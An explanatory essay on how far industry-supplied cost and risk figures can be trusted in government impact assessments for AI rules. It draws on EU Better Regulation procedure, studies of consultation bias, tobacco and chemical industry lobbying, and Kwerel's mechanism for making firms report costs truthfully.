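# How reliable are industry-informed impact assessments for deciding AI safety rules?

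## What an impact assessment is and where industry evidence enters it

An impact assessment is a report that officials write before their government adopts a rule, comparing the expected effects of the possible ways of dealing with a problem, including doing nothing. For each option, they forecast who will pay, how much, and how much harm the option will prevent. Governments have published such reports for decades on subjects such as air pollution and workplace chemicals, and they now write them for artificial intelligence (AI) too. The European Commission, the EU's executive and in principle the only body that can propose EU laws, published one in April 2021 with its proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which has been in force since 2024.

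An assessment is industry-informed when it relies on figures or arguments from the firms that the rule would bind, or from bodies that represent them. Most assessments are industry-informed to some degree. Officials don't know, for example, how many hours an engineer needs to test and document a piece of software, so they have little choice but to rely on the engineer's employer, which would also have to pay for that work.

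Suppose, with invented figures, that a duty to test some kind of AI system would cost firms €30 million a year and prevent €50 million of harm. If officials accept an industry estimate of €60 million, a worthwhile rule looks like a waste of money. The same thing happens if they get the cost right but count only €20 million of the harm because nobody has quantified the rest. Conversely, underestimating the cost or exaggerating the danger can lead a government to adopt a rule that costs more than it is worth.

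### The steps of an EU assessment

The Commission calls its system for preparing laws "Better Regulation". It carried out its first impact assessments in 2002, by the account in the European Court of Auditors' *Law-making in the European Union after almost 20 years of Better Regulation* (2020). Under the European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021), officials must describe the problem, set objectives, work out options, estimate their impacts, name a preferred option where appropriate, and explain how they will later check the results. The guidelines are instructions to staff, and a much longer toolbox supplies the methods. (The AI Act's assessment came out half a year before these guidelines, under a version from 2017.)

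A hypothetical rule, used here to illustrate the steps of an impact assessment, requires developers of software that ranks job applicants to test it for discrimination and keep records of the tests.

Officials begin with the problem, meaning the harm, who suffers it, and why the market or existing law does not already deal with it. For the hiring rule, they would look at academic studies, court cases and complaints. Developers can respond to the consultation with internal test results, or argue that discrimination law already covers the matter. A developer often knows about failures that nobody outside the company has seen, and it can choose which to mention.

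The baseline is the assumed course of events without the rule, and officials count only what the rule adds to it. If most developers would soon start testing anyway because their customers demand it, a rule requiring tests adds little cost and prevents little additional harm. Firms are usually the best source on their own plans, but their claims can seem to conflict. If a trade association argues that its members already test responsibly and also that a duty to test would ruin them, it needs to explain what the extra costs would be. Outside audits and paperwork, for example, can add costs even where testing is routine.

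The assessment then sets out the options, which might be a voluntary code, a duty for large developers only, or a duty for everyone. An industry association can propose self-regulation or a narrower scope at this stage. Sometimes politicians have settled the list beforehand. *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), a review of the system by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, notes that national governments or the European Parliament have often called for a particular option before the analysis starts.

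Most industry evidence goes into the estimate of impacts. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) sets out the method, which separates several kinds of cost. Direct compliance costs are what regulated parties spend to meet the rule, through changes to their products and processes, paperwork and any fees. Public authorities bear the cost of enforcement. Indirect costs fall on other people or show up later, for example as lost investment or less competition. To estimate the direct costs, officials survey firms, interview managers and read trade association reports, or hire a consultancy to do this.

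A consultancy's study can obscure where a figure came from. If an association publishes an estimate, a consultancy cites it and the European Commission cites the consultancy, readers of the assessment see the number attributed to the consultancy. In its April 2026 policy paper *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, the Commission undertook to rely on its own staff and expertise as far as possible.

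Finally, the officials compare the options, and the commissioners make the political choice. The Commission wants costs and benefits quantified where feasible, but this is often not possible. Bruegel, citing the Commission's own reviewers, reports that on average only 40% of impact assessments estimate costs fully, and that officials quantify benefits even less. Readers therefore regularly have to compare a cost in money with a benefit described only in words. Benefits are harder to quantify partly because they spread across society and take longer to appear, while costs tend to fall on a specific group. For example, developers of hiring software can estimate what a rule would cost them, but the applicants it would save from an unfair rejection would not know that it had helped them.

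The forecast also covers the effects of the proposal, which may differ a good deal from the final law. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, can rewrite a proposal heavily, and according to the European Commission, neither currently assesses the impact of its own amendments.

### Consultation and review

Firms can put their case at several stages. For a proposal with an impact assessment, the 2021 guidelines require an online public consultation, open to anyone and normally lasting at least 12 weeks. Officials can add targeted consultations, such as interviews, workshops or surveys of people they select, and may use these instead of the public consultation for very technical matters. After the Commission adopts its proposal, the public has eight weeks to comment on it and on the finished assessment.

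Under the guidelines, officials should seek a whole spectrum of views to avoid "skewed conclusions promoted by specific constituencies". The anti-corruption group Transparency International EU quotes that sentence at the front of its critical report *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), and objects that the Commission's revision of the rules does not require targeted consultations to be balanced. Complainants in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) say that one newer format, the "reality check", in which officials ask practitioners how a law is working, usually brings in only company representatives. The complainants are civil society organisations with a stake of their own. Still, the format is designed to collect practical experience of complying with a law, and companies have most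 of that experience.

Before the proposal can move on, the draft assessment goes to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal review body, which in 2020 consisted of four senior Commission officials and three outside appointees. The Board gives one of three opinions. If the opinion is positive, the department proceeds and takes the Board's advice into account. If it is "positive with reservations", the department proceeds but must revise the report. If it is negative, the department must submit an amended version. Formally, a department needs a positive opinion before it can consult the rest of the Commission on the proposal. In practice, the commissioners can go ahead without one, as they did with a 2022 proposal on companies' duties in their supply chains, which had received two negative opinions.

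The April 2026 paper loosened several of these rules with immediate effect. The Commission may now cut the 12 weeks by up to six if it also consults in other ways. For "targeted initiatives", which adjust an existing law without significantly changing its aims, the Board makes recommendations but no longer grades the assessment. For urgent proposals the Commission prepares an assessment "where feasible", and in extreme cases a single commissioner can waive the usual steps, with an analytical paper due within three months after the proposal. According to a commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2026), the urgent track effectively suspends the 12-week minimum. Exceptions were already common. The environmental law group ClientEarth (2026) cites a count by the Parliament's research service in which 62 of 80 proposals since December 2024 had no impact assessment.

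In the United States, the analysis mostly comes later, when federal agencies write detailed rules under statutes that Congress has already passed. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews the significant rules and can send them back. Agencies usually publish their draft figures with the proposed rule, so firms can challenge them, and the agency has to answer the important objections before it finalizes the rule. In the EU, the main public consultation normally takes place before the figures exist. The British system relies on an outside panel, the Regulatory Policy Committee, which says it gives ministers an opinion on the quality of the evidence and leaves them to decide whether to proceed.

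### The basic cost formula

The toolbox breaks the estimate of adjustment costs into eight steps, but the core of it is one multiplication:

compliance cost = cost per system × number of systems affected × (1 − share already met)

Some firms already do what the rule requires, so the rule does not cause that spending. Officials subtract this business-as-usual share, the part of a requirement that firms would meet anyway, from the rule's estimated cost.

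Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hiring rule's testing and record-keeping cost €30,000 per system per year, that 2,000 systems are on the market, and that developers already do 40% of the work. The rule then costs €30,000 × 2,000 × 0.6 = €36 million a year. An official who forgot to subtract the 40% that is business as usual would report €60 million.

Firms can influence every factor. The cost per system depends on how long the work takes, which officials usually learn from surveys, interviews, or comparison with similar tasks, according to the toolbox. Officials are supposed to use the time a "normally efficient business" would take, so that badly run firms do not push the figure up, but somebody has to judge what is normal. They often estimate the business-as-usual share by consulting stakeholders or experts. Sometimes they can get a more independent estimate by looking at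 how much of the work is already done by similar organisations that the rule does not cover. Nobody keeps a register of a product that no law has yet regulated, so officials may estimate the number of systems from market research or an association's count of its members' products.

Because the factors multiply, modest errors compound. If each factor is a fifth higher, the cost per system rises to €36,000, the number of systems to 2,400, and the share of the work that still has to be done from 60% to 72%. None of these changes would look extreme in a survey, but together they raise the original forecast by 73%, to €62.2 million.

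In a careful assessment, officials also separate one-off from yearly costs and discount costs in later years. They work out the business-as-usual share separately for each requirement, since developers may test thoroughly but keep poor records. They are also supposed to consider whether costs will fall as firms gain experience. The European Commission acknowledges in the toolbox that without reliable data and robust assumptions, the results are only "indicative of the relative magnitude" of costs across options.

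If an error inflates every rule's estimated compliance cost by the same 73%, the ranking of the rules by cost doesn't change. But doing nothing still has a compliance cost of zero, so every rule looks more expensive compared with having no rule. Inflated costs can therefore change the decision about whether to adopt a rule at all, even if they don't affect the choice between two rules.

### Inaccuracy, bias and cause

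People who complain that industry inflates these forecasts are claiming that the forecasts are wrong, that they are too high, and that the firms' evidence is the cause. Forecasts can be wrong without being too high, and they can be too high for reasons other than the firms' evidence.

To find out whether a forecast was wrong, a researcher has to compare the ex ante estimate, made before the rule applied, with an ex post estimate of what happened afterwards. Each comparison takes years, needs a researcher willing to do it, and gives the forecast error for only one rule.

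Bias is error that tends in one direction across many estimates, while scatter is error in both directions. If five of ten cost forecasts are 50% too high and the other five are 50% too low, the forecasts are very inaccurate but have no bias. If all ten are 15% too high, each is much closer to the truth, but they all tilt decisions against regulating. A single forecast can't show which pattern it belongs to, so one famous overestimate proves very little about assessments in general. Averaging can also mislead. A forecast of double the true cost and a forecast of half the true cost miss by the same factor, but their ratios of forecast to outcome, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25, which looks like overestimation.

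The cause of forecasting errors is the hardest thing to establish. If forecasts do run high on average, firms may have exaggerated, but there are other explanations. Engineers may have found a cheaper way to comply once the rule forced them to look. Legislators may have softened the rule after the forecast. Some firms may have ignored the law, which would lower the measured cost. Better evidence would be two estimates for the same rule, one from firms' data and one from an independent source, both checked against the outcome. Firms could also exaggerate and the final assessment still be about right, because officials expected the exaggeration and lowered the numbers.

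The same applies to estimates of risk, except that the outcome is harder to observe because nobody can directly count the accidents a rule prevented.

A good procedure does not guarantee an accurate forecast. The European Court of Auditors reported that the Commission had the highest score for stakeholder engagement and the third highest for impact assessment in a 2018 comparison by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Those scores are based on consulting, publishing and reviewing, not on whether the forecasts came true. A good process can still produce a bad forecast when nobody, inside industry or out, yet knows what a new kind of test will cost. Errors can also cancel out by luck. For example, if officials put the cost per system a fifth too high and the number of systems a fifth too low, the total is only 4% too low. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board can check that a department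 consulted widely, showed its assumptions and multiplied correctly, but it has to take largely on trust an assumption that developers were already doing 40% of the work.

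## Who answers consultations and whether it changes the result

Officials who want to know how much testing developers already do usually ask the developers, and a consultation is the formal way to do this. Firms can shift the outcome in their favour by answering in greater numbers than anyone else, by persuading officials to adopt what they ask for, or by helping to design the procedure that officials must follow. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a ministry can receive a thousand company letters and change nothing, and a company can help decide what every consultation must ask without ever answering one.

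### Who takes part

Binderkrantz, Blom-Hansen and Senninger studied 368 major Commission initiatives from 2011 to 2016 in *Countering Bias?* (2019), a conference paper that preceded a 2021 journal article. They recorded from each published impact assessment how officials had consulted and which kinds of groups had taken part. Two coders read the reports, and on the 38 that both read, their agreement averaged 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The figures are therefore usable but somewhat imprecise.

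The table shows the percentage of cases in which each kind of group took part, for the four formats where the reports named the participants. NGOs here are non-governmental organisations that represent citizens' interests, such as consumer or environmental groups.

| Format | Cases | Business | Public authorities | NGOs | Individual citizens | Trade unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open online consultation | 225 | 90% | 92% | 66% | 66% | 20% |
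| Stakeholder conference | 114 | 75% | 82% | 51% | 5% | 16% |
| Department's meetings with selected outsiders | 175 | 61% | 66% | 34% | 0% | 14% |
| Online consultation by invitation | 21 | 81% | 48% | 24% | 5% | 24% |

Business took part more often than NGOs in every format, but the gap was proportionally smallest when anyone could answer online. In meetings with selected outsiders, business was present almost twice as often as NGOs. The gap was also wider for proposals that regulated a specific industry, where business groups took part in 97% of cases and NGOs in 61%, than for general legislation not aimed at business, where they took part in 76% and 74%. A duty to test hiring software would be a rule for a specific industry.

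Recording only whether each kind of group took part is a crude measure, because ninety companies count the same as one charity. The information also comes from the Commission's own reports, and officials want to look as if they followed the guidelines. Binderkrantz and colleagues raise this worry, but say they were reassured by the exact dates, participant numbers and responses in the hundreds of reports they read. For example, a 2012 assessment on moving car registrations between countries had a 22-page annex on consultation, with an analysis of 828 replies. Such detail makes it unlikely that officials invented consultations, though they could still leave out informal contacts such as phone calls.

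According to Binderkrantz and colleagues, Rasmussen and Carroll analysed 220 online consultations from 2001 to 2010 and found that business dominated them even more than it dominates the population of EU interest groups. Rasmussen and Carroll used the EU's register of lobbying organisations to represent that population, and nobody knows how far the register itself leans towards business. If companies and their associations made up four-fifths of the register, for example, a consultation with four-fifths of its replies from business would look neutral by this test.

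I don't think anyone has a good definition of a balanced consultation. A consultation on a rule that binds fifty firms will naturally get most of its replies from those firms, and there's nothing wrong with that. For an impact assessment, it matters more whether anyone outside the industry can check the firms' figures.

Binderkrantz and colleagues also summarise a study by Røed and Hansen of 350 online consultations between 2001 and 2012. It found that participation was more lopsided when the proposal was complex and less so when it was prominent. AI rules are technical but also get a lot of public attention, so this result doesn't tell us how lopsided participation in consultations on them will be. The Commission's 2020 consultation on AI did at least use the open online format, in which Binderkrantz and colleagues found the widest mix of participants.

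Some evidence is more favourable to the Commission. Quittkat and Kotzian studied the departments for employment and for health and consumers between 2000 and 2007, and concluded that both had reached every category of participant. Bunea analysed two exercises, in 2012 and 2014, in which the Commission asked stakeholders what they thought of its consultations, and found that the Commission had created conditions for reducing bias. But the people who answer a Commission questionnaire about consultation are mostly those it already reaches.

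Whether openness helps is also disputed. A study found more diversity and less business dominance where officials had used closed methods, according to its authors' summary on the London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2021). The two findings may be compatible. At least one NGO will probably answer an open questionnaire, which counts as presence in Binderkrantz and colleagues' data, but any company can answer too. Officials who choose the participants can limit the number of companies and seek out people who are missing. They can also do the reverse, as critics say they do with the company-only "reality checks".

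Business dominates in the United States as well. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) collects several earlier counts. Coglianese found that businesses took part in 96% of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules he examined, and national environmental groups in 44%. Cropper and colleagues found that environmentalists took part in 49% of decisions between 1975 and 1989 on cancelling pesticides.

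The usual explanation for who responds is that some parties have much more at stake than others. A factory owner who faces a bill of several million dollars will pay someone to read a long technical proposal, but a resident who would breathe slightly cleaner air will not. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that when costs fall on a few parties and benefits spread thinly over everyone, the agency risks capture, meaning that it comes to serve the firms it regulates, unless somebody takes up the public's cause. In US rulemaking, a group that files no detailed comments also generally loses the right to raise the matter in court later.

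But Wilson also observed that the EPA had to deal with as many complaints and lawsuits from environmentalists as from industry. An organised public can catch up with industry on subjects it cares about, though it is much less likely to do so on details like the hourly cost of a test.

### Whose views officials adopt

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) summarises a study by Magat and others (1986) of the limits the EPA wrote on factories' water pollution between 1972 and 1978. A contractor drafted a document for the EPA, which then published a proposal and later a final rule. The affected industries wrote most of the comments, and practically all of those on specifics such as the predicted costs and the required reductions. Environmental groups commented rarely, and mainly about how fast the EPA was working. The EPA loosened the limits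 and raised its cost estimates between the contractor's document and the proposal, and again between the proposal and the final rule.

A looser limit should cost less to meet, so if the estimates rose anyway, officials must have changed their minds about what the work costs as well as how much of it to require. Industry comments are the most likely cause, because hardly anyone else commented on costs. But the higher estimate may be more accurate, since the contractor's first figure may have been too low, and engineers who have priced the equipment are well placed to point that out.

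Yackee and Yackee (2006) tested for business influence using almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules and that other commenters did not. They also found that business influence was greater when businesses wrote a larger share of the comments. According to Wagner and colleagues, businesses wrote 57% of these comments and non-governmental organisations 22%.

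Golden (1998) reached a different result. She examined eight federal rules and found that agencies generally resisted major changes. When they made changes, they tended to side with commenters who already supported the proposal. Eight rules is a small sample, and I'd give more weight to Yackee and Yackee's sample. But theirs covered lower-profile rules, where business comments face the least competition, so their result may not apply to a law that gets weekly press coverage.

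Lobbying continues after the comment period. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 US rules that had gone through White House review and found that lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the rule. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did, so a lack of opposition alone can't explain business groups' success.

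### Why a match doesn't prove influence

Studies like these compare what commenters asked for with what the agency then changed, but the two can match for reasons other than influence.

Harrington and colleagues report the conventional wisdom that US agencies propose fairly strict rules with a tacit understanding that they will soften them later. Agency staff often defend this as a way to pressure firms that are reluctant to reveal their internal cost data. For example, an agency that wants developers to test hiring software once a year might propose twice a year. If eighty firms ask for once a year and the agency agrees, a researcher would record eighty successful comments, even though the agency had wanted annual testing from the start.

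Firms may also be right. If eighty of them point out that a proposed test requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which the law forbids them to collect, a sensible official will change the rule, and would have done so if only one firm had written. The comments caused the change, but it would be strange to call that a bias towards business.

The influence of comments is also hard to measure. Wagner and colleagues studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. For each rule, law students went through the EPA's published discussion of the significant comments and marked whether the agency had agreed to weaken or strengthen the rule in response. The EPA generally doesn't name the industry commenters in these discussions, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry and requests to strengthen it came from public interest groups. They support this by pointing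 out that rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes. This correlation is a reasonable check on the assumption but much weaker evidence of influence, because a badly drafted or unusually demanding rule would attract more industry comments and also need more corrections, even if the comments had no effect on the EPA.

The method can also miss real influence. US courts can strike down a final rule if it departs too far from the proposal, so the EPA has a strong reason to settle the substance before it publishes anything. Wagner and colleagues expect most of the agency's working relationships at that early stage to be with regulated firms. If firms persuade the agency at that stage not to require an outside audit, researchers have no comment to code and no change to observe. Once the proposal is out, the firms only need to ask for small technical amendments, which are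 easy to grant. Accepting a campaign group's objection to the basic design, however, may force the agency to publish a new proposal and consult again.

Better evidence would come from cases where the mix of commenters changed for reasons unrelated to the rules. For example, an environmental group might run out of money halfway through a long series of similar rules. If the later rules were weaker than the earlier ones, the group's absence would be the likely cause. Cases this clear are hard to find.

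Business comments probably do change US rules, as the studies of water limits, ordinary rulemaking and White House review all suggest. Those studies provide less evidence on whether the rules or the cost estimates got worse, and their findings can't be applied directly to the EU. An American agency can lose a lawsuit for ignoring a detailed technical comment, whereas the Commission's consultation guidelines aren't legally binding. Binderkrantz and colleagues have the broadest EU data described here, but they measured only who had access and say they can't draw conclusions about influence.

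### The case for listening to firms

Officials have good reasons to listen to business. Harrington and colleagues note that industry supplies, directly or indirectly, most of the data behind US cost estimates. Binderkrantz and colleagues point out that the Commission deals with complicated subjects and has limited expertise of its own. Without the firms' answers, officials would have to guess at much of the cost formula. Firms may have reasons to slant those answers, but a slanted answer from someone who has done the work can still be better than an outsider's guess, particularly if officials know the likely direction of the slant.

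Officials also know about the imbalance. In a 2001 white paper, the Commission promised to reduce the risk of policymakers "just listening to one side of the argument", and it had already started to fund NGOs as a counterweight to business. Consulting widely is also in the Commission's own interest. Bunea and Thomson looked at 151 controversial issues in 54 proposals and found that the Commission did better in bargaining with the Parliament and national governments when it had consulted widely beforehand. Binderkrantz and colleagues conclude that the Commission may be able to offset business influence by choosing the right consultation format.

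I think this is true of the general debate about a rule but much less true of the cost estimates. An open consultation brings in NGOs that can explain why a rule is needed and whom it would protect, but rarely anyone with a second estimate of the hours per test. The environmental groups in the water pollution study could have commented on the cost figures but wrote about the pace of the work instead. So a consultation can look balanced by number of participants and still leave the cost estimates to the firms.

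### Who shaped the procedure

Industry has also lobbied over the impact assessment procedure itself, and unusually, internal company documents record it. Lawsuits in the United States forced the big tobacco companies to publish these documents. In *Working the System* (2010), Smith, Fooks and colleagues searched them for evidence of how British American Tobacco (BAT) had approached EU impact assessment. They reviewed just under 6,800 documents, found 714 relevant ones, and compared them with published sources and 16 interviews, eight with current or former Commission staff. A tobacco control partnership funded the work through a Cancer Research UK grant, and the researchers are openly hostile to the industry, but they quote the documents at length.

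BAT's managers were worried about bans on smoking in public places and on tobacco advertising, so they wanted a legal requirement that governments formally assess risks and weigh costs against benefits before legislating. According to an internal summary, the aim was that a government would have to make a convincing case that second-hand smoke harms non-smokers, and that a ban would bring significant health benefits, before it could ban smoking in public. Smith and colleagues also found that BAT had been advised that qualitative benefits are often harder to assess than quantifiable costs, and concluded that the company knew a duty to quantify might work in its favour.

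A consultancy, Charles Barker, advised BAT to work through a "front" organisation and to recruit other well-known companies. BAT approached the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, which set up a forum on risk assessment. Members or participants included Shell, Bayer, SmithKline Beecham and Coca-Cola. In 1996 and 1997, while governments were renegotiating the EU treaty, the companies and their allies lobbied the member states that seemed most receptive. The resulting Treaty of Amsterdam includes a protocol, tabled by the UK, under which the Commission should consult widely before proposing laws and keep burdens on businesses and others minimal and proportionate. BAT described this as "an important victory" in an internal summary.

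The campaign then turned to how the Commission would apply the protocol. In 1998 the UK government officially sponsored a conference on the subject that BAT had helped organise and agreed to fund. In a 2001 paper for a Commission pilot study on business impact assessment, the European Policy Centre complained that officials consulted stakeholders too little. BAT's head of science and regulation had chaired the steering group of the forum that contributed to the paper. The Commission's minimum standards for consultation took effect in January 2003. None of the Commission staff Smith and colleagues interviewed knew that the tobacco industry had been involved. In a follow-up paper, *Corporate Coalitions and Policy Making in the European Union*, Smith, Fooks and colleagues treat the episode as part of the origins of the whole "Better Regulation" programme.

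It's less clear how much difference BAT made. The summary that claims victory is a company's account of its own success, and lobbyists have every reason to exaggerate what they achieved. Europe's main employers' federation already supported cost-benefit analysis in 1995, and Smith and colleagues accept that it might have pushed for the same thing without BAT. The European Community had introduced a weak form of business impact assessment as early as 1986, and the consultation standards were partly a response to the 1999 scandal in which the whole Commission resigned. I suspect the EU would have adopted some kind of impact assessment anyway, and that the campaign brought it forward and strengthened its emphasis on burdens.

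BAT also didn't get quite what it wanted. Since 2002 the Commission's assessments have been supposed to cover economic, environmental and social effects together, but reviewers found that economic effects got the most attention. More than half of the 137 assessments from 2005 and 2006 didn't contain the word "health", though some of those proposals presumably had nothing to do with health. Charles Barker had warned BAT that other lobbies, such as environmental campaigners, might hijack the new rules. In a sense this happened, because civil society groups relied on the same body of Better Regulation rules when they complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's recent shortcuts.

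Companies have used the procedure since then. In the UK, the Tobacco Manufacturers' Association responded to the government's draft assessment of an EU tobacco law by submitting higher estimates of compliance costs and complaining about poor consultation. In 2008 a tobacco company wrote to the Commission's Impact Assessment Board, the forerunner of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, to object to an unpublished assessment on smoke-free environments. Smith and colleagues concluded that such efforts had so far delayed tobacco laws but hadn't blocked or significantly weakened them.

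They think the chemical industry did better with REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. The Commission's online consultation on it in 2003 drew some 6,400 responses, but the cost figures came from far fewer people. The industry hired several consultancies to write impact assessments, so many of the firms in Europe that could do this work already had an industry client. When the Commission's research department wanted an official study, it hired Arthur D. Little, which was already writing one for the German chemical industry and used the same parameters and methods for both. Its estimate of the cost to industry was 300 to 600 times the Commission's most conservative figure. The gap would be smaller if the estimate were compared with higher figures in the Commission's range.

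After further lobbying, the Commission signed an agreement with the industry that brought three industry-sponsored studies into its own assessment. It invited NGOs into a working group to monitor the studies. Two NGOs withdrew in July 2004, complaining that the methods weren't transparent and that the studies put too much weight on the risks to business.

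## Why firms may misstate what a rule will cost

The chemical industry's estimate of what REACH would cost was hundreds of times the Commission's lowest figure. A firm can overstate a cost because it gains from a weaker rule, or because it has never worked out what complying would cost. The estimate looks the same either way, so the size of the gap doesn't show that anyone lied.

### Honest figures that are too high

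Firms know more than officials about what it takes to comply, but they usually don't know the cheapest way to meet a proposed rule because nobody has looked for it yet. Harrington and colleagues describe how a firm's analyst, when officials ask what a proposal would cost, may simply give the price of something already on the market. A better estimate would take engineering work, which the firm may not want to pay for while the proposal can still change.

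In an invented example, complying with the proposed testing rule would cost the developer of hiring software €300,000 if it bought an existing testing service. A €50,000 engineering study would find a way to do the same tests for €100,000. If the developer sees a one-in-five chance that the rule will pass as proposed, the study would save it €40,000 on average, which is less than the study costs, so it makes sense to skip the study and report €300,000. If the rule then passes, the study becomes worth doing, and the developer ends up spending €150,000 including the study, half its honest forecast. The developer also has a reason to avoid finding a cheaper method early, since officials who heard about it would be more likely to adopt the rule.

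Harrington and colleagues mention a US decision on how much hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, to tolerate in cattle. Officials worked from an estimate that a limit of 0.5 parts per million would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Once the limit was official, farmers took steps to protect their herds and had to destroy three animals.

Firms often comply in ways that nobody forecast. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) reviewed 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules and found that for nearly 70% of the rules, firms had complied in substantially different ways from those the agency expected. When a firm picks a different method, it is usually a cheaper one. But costs can exceed the forecast when analysts count on a technology that never arrives. This could happen with a new kind of AI test, which may have no existing version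 to price.

Firms' cost figures can influence the official estimate even when officials try to produce their own. According to Harrington and colleagues, the EPA often hires contractors for its cost studies, and the contractors hire industry experts, many of them former employees of the industry. Trade associations also commission studies without being asked, as the US car industry did on low-emission vehicles. Officials may doubt such a study, but they have to explain why their own figure is so much lower, which can lead them to raise it.

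### When a false figure pays

Other misstatements are deliberate. Kwerel (1977), in *To Tell the Truth*, studied firms that know exactly what cutting pollution would cost them and officials who have to ask the firms for those costs. Whether a firm gains by overstating or understating its costs depends on how the officials will use its answer.

A small example shows why. A firm emits *e* units of pollution, and cutting one more unit costs it *a* − *e*, where only the firm knows *a*. The true *a* is 10. Without regulation the firm emits 10 units, because at that level the next cut costs it almost nothing, and each further cut costs more. One more unit of pollution does *e* of damage, which the officials know. The best level of emissions is where the cost of another cut equals the damage it would prevent:

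10 − e = e, so e = 5

The officials can't solve this equation without knowing *a*, so they ask the firm, which reports a number *r*. They assume *a* equals *r*, solve *r* − *e* = *e*, and conclude that the best level is *r*/2.

Suppose first that they set a limit of *r*/2 units and charge nothing for pollution below it. An honest firm reports 10, so it has to cut its pollution from 10 units to 5. The cost of cutting one more unit rises steadily from 0 to 5, so the total is 5²/2 = 12.5. If the firm reports 14, the limit is 7 and it pays only 3²/2 = 4.5. If it reports 20, the limit is 10 and it pays nothing. A firm that expects a limit therefore gains by exaggerating its costs.

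Suppose instead that the officials charge a fee of *r*/2 per unit and let the firm decide how much to emit. An honest firm faces a fee of 5. It makes every cut that costs less than the fee, so it cuts 5 units for 12.5 and pays 25 in fees on the other 5, for a total of 37.5. If it reports 6, the fee is only 3, so it cuts 3 units for 4.5 and pays 21 in fees on the other 7, for a total of 25.5. A firm that expects a fee therefore gains by understating its costs. Falsely reporting 14 under a limit or 6 under a fee leaves emissions at 7 units instead of 5.

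Kwerel's solution combines the two instruments so that the two temptations cancel out. In an example industry of many firms, the firms' true costs together give *a* = 10, and their reports together give *r*. The officials auction *r*/2 permits, each allowing one unit of pollution, and promise to pay *r*/2 for every unused permit a firm holds.

If the firms exaggerate and report 14, the officials issue seven permits. On their own, seven permits would trade at 3, because that is what it costs to cut emissions just below seven units. But nobody will sell a permit for 3 when the government pays 7 for it, so the price is 7. If the firms report 6, the officials issue only three permits. Cutting emissions below three units costs 7, so the firms bid the price of the scarce permits up to 7. In general, the price is the larger of two numbers:

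permit price = max(r/2, 10 − r/2)

The first number rises with *r* and the second falls, and they are equal at *r* = 10, where the price is 5. A higher or lower report makes permits more expensive. Since the firms have to buy their permits, they do best by telling the truth.

The table shows what the industry pays in total under each arrangement, counting the cost of cutting pollution and all payments to and from the government.

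| Report r | Free limit | Fee | Kwerel's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 45.5 |
| 10 (the truth) | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 14 | 4.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |

Kwerel's scheme depends on some demanding conditions. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, point out that it needs a competitive market in permits, and so a large number of firms. They also note that a firm benefits from telling the truth only if it expects the others to do the same. Montero (2006), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, showed that the scheme fails if the government gives the permits away. In the example, firms that reported 14 would get seven free permits. They would spend 24.5 on cutting emissions to three units and sell the four spare permits back for 28, making a profit of 3.5 from being regulated.

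Montero proposed a version that works even with a single firm. The firm buys its permits and then gets part of the money back, so that its net payment equals the damage its pollution does. In the example, the refund is half, so an honest firm pays 25 for five permits, gets 12.5 back and spends 12.5 on cutting emissions, for a total cost of 25. If it reports either 6 or 14, its total cost rises to 29.

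### Do people respond to these incentives?

Students playing polluting firms misreported their emissions in a laboratory experiment described in *Tell the Truth or Not?* (Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2019). The 623 students, at a Malaysian university, played for money, alone or in industries of two or three. Each student saw how much the firm would emit without regulation and then reported a figure, which determined how many permits the firm received. An on-screen calculator showed how any report would affect the firm's profit.

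After ten rounds of practice, students who played a lone firm and got their permits free overstated their emissions by 93 to 100%. Those who had to buy permits at full price understated them by 29 to 33%. They didn't understate them further because a firm that reported too little also received too few permits and had to cut its emissions more. With Montero's refund, lone firms' reports were on average within about 1% of the truth.

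Exaggeration did much more harm than understatement. With one firm and free permits, the combined cost of pollution damage and emissions cuts was about twice the lowest possible total. When the firm paid for its permits, the combined cost was only about a tenth above that minimum. With three firms and free permits, students exaggerated more, overstating by more than 200%, because a firm lost part of its share if its rivals inflated their reports and it didn't. Understatement shrank to around 10%, since each of the three firms had less influence on the price.

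The experiment is good evidence that students find a profitable lie when a calculator shows them exactly what each lie would earn and nobody punishes lying. It is much weaker evidence of how often companies lie to officials. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a firm lied or made a mistake. Before the United States began trading sulfur dioxide permits, the EPA surveyed polluters about their costs, and their answers were too high. Requate and colleagues write that the firms "over-reported (or over-estimated)" their costs, without saying which.

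### How far the model fits AI rules

A duty to test an AI system, document it or submit it to an audit resembles the free limit. The developer pays for the required work but not for the remaining risk, and it can expect officials to require less if the work looks expensive. In Kwerel's model, such a firm gains by exaggerating its costs. The model gives little reason to expect firms to understate costs unless governments start charging for risk.

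His remedy doesn't carry over to AI as easily. Officials would need a unit of risk for trading permits, and nobody has one that covers both a hiring tool that rejects qualified women and a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Dasgupta and colleagues warned that the scheme becomes cumbersome, if not unworkable, when different firms' pollutants do different kinds of damage.

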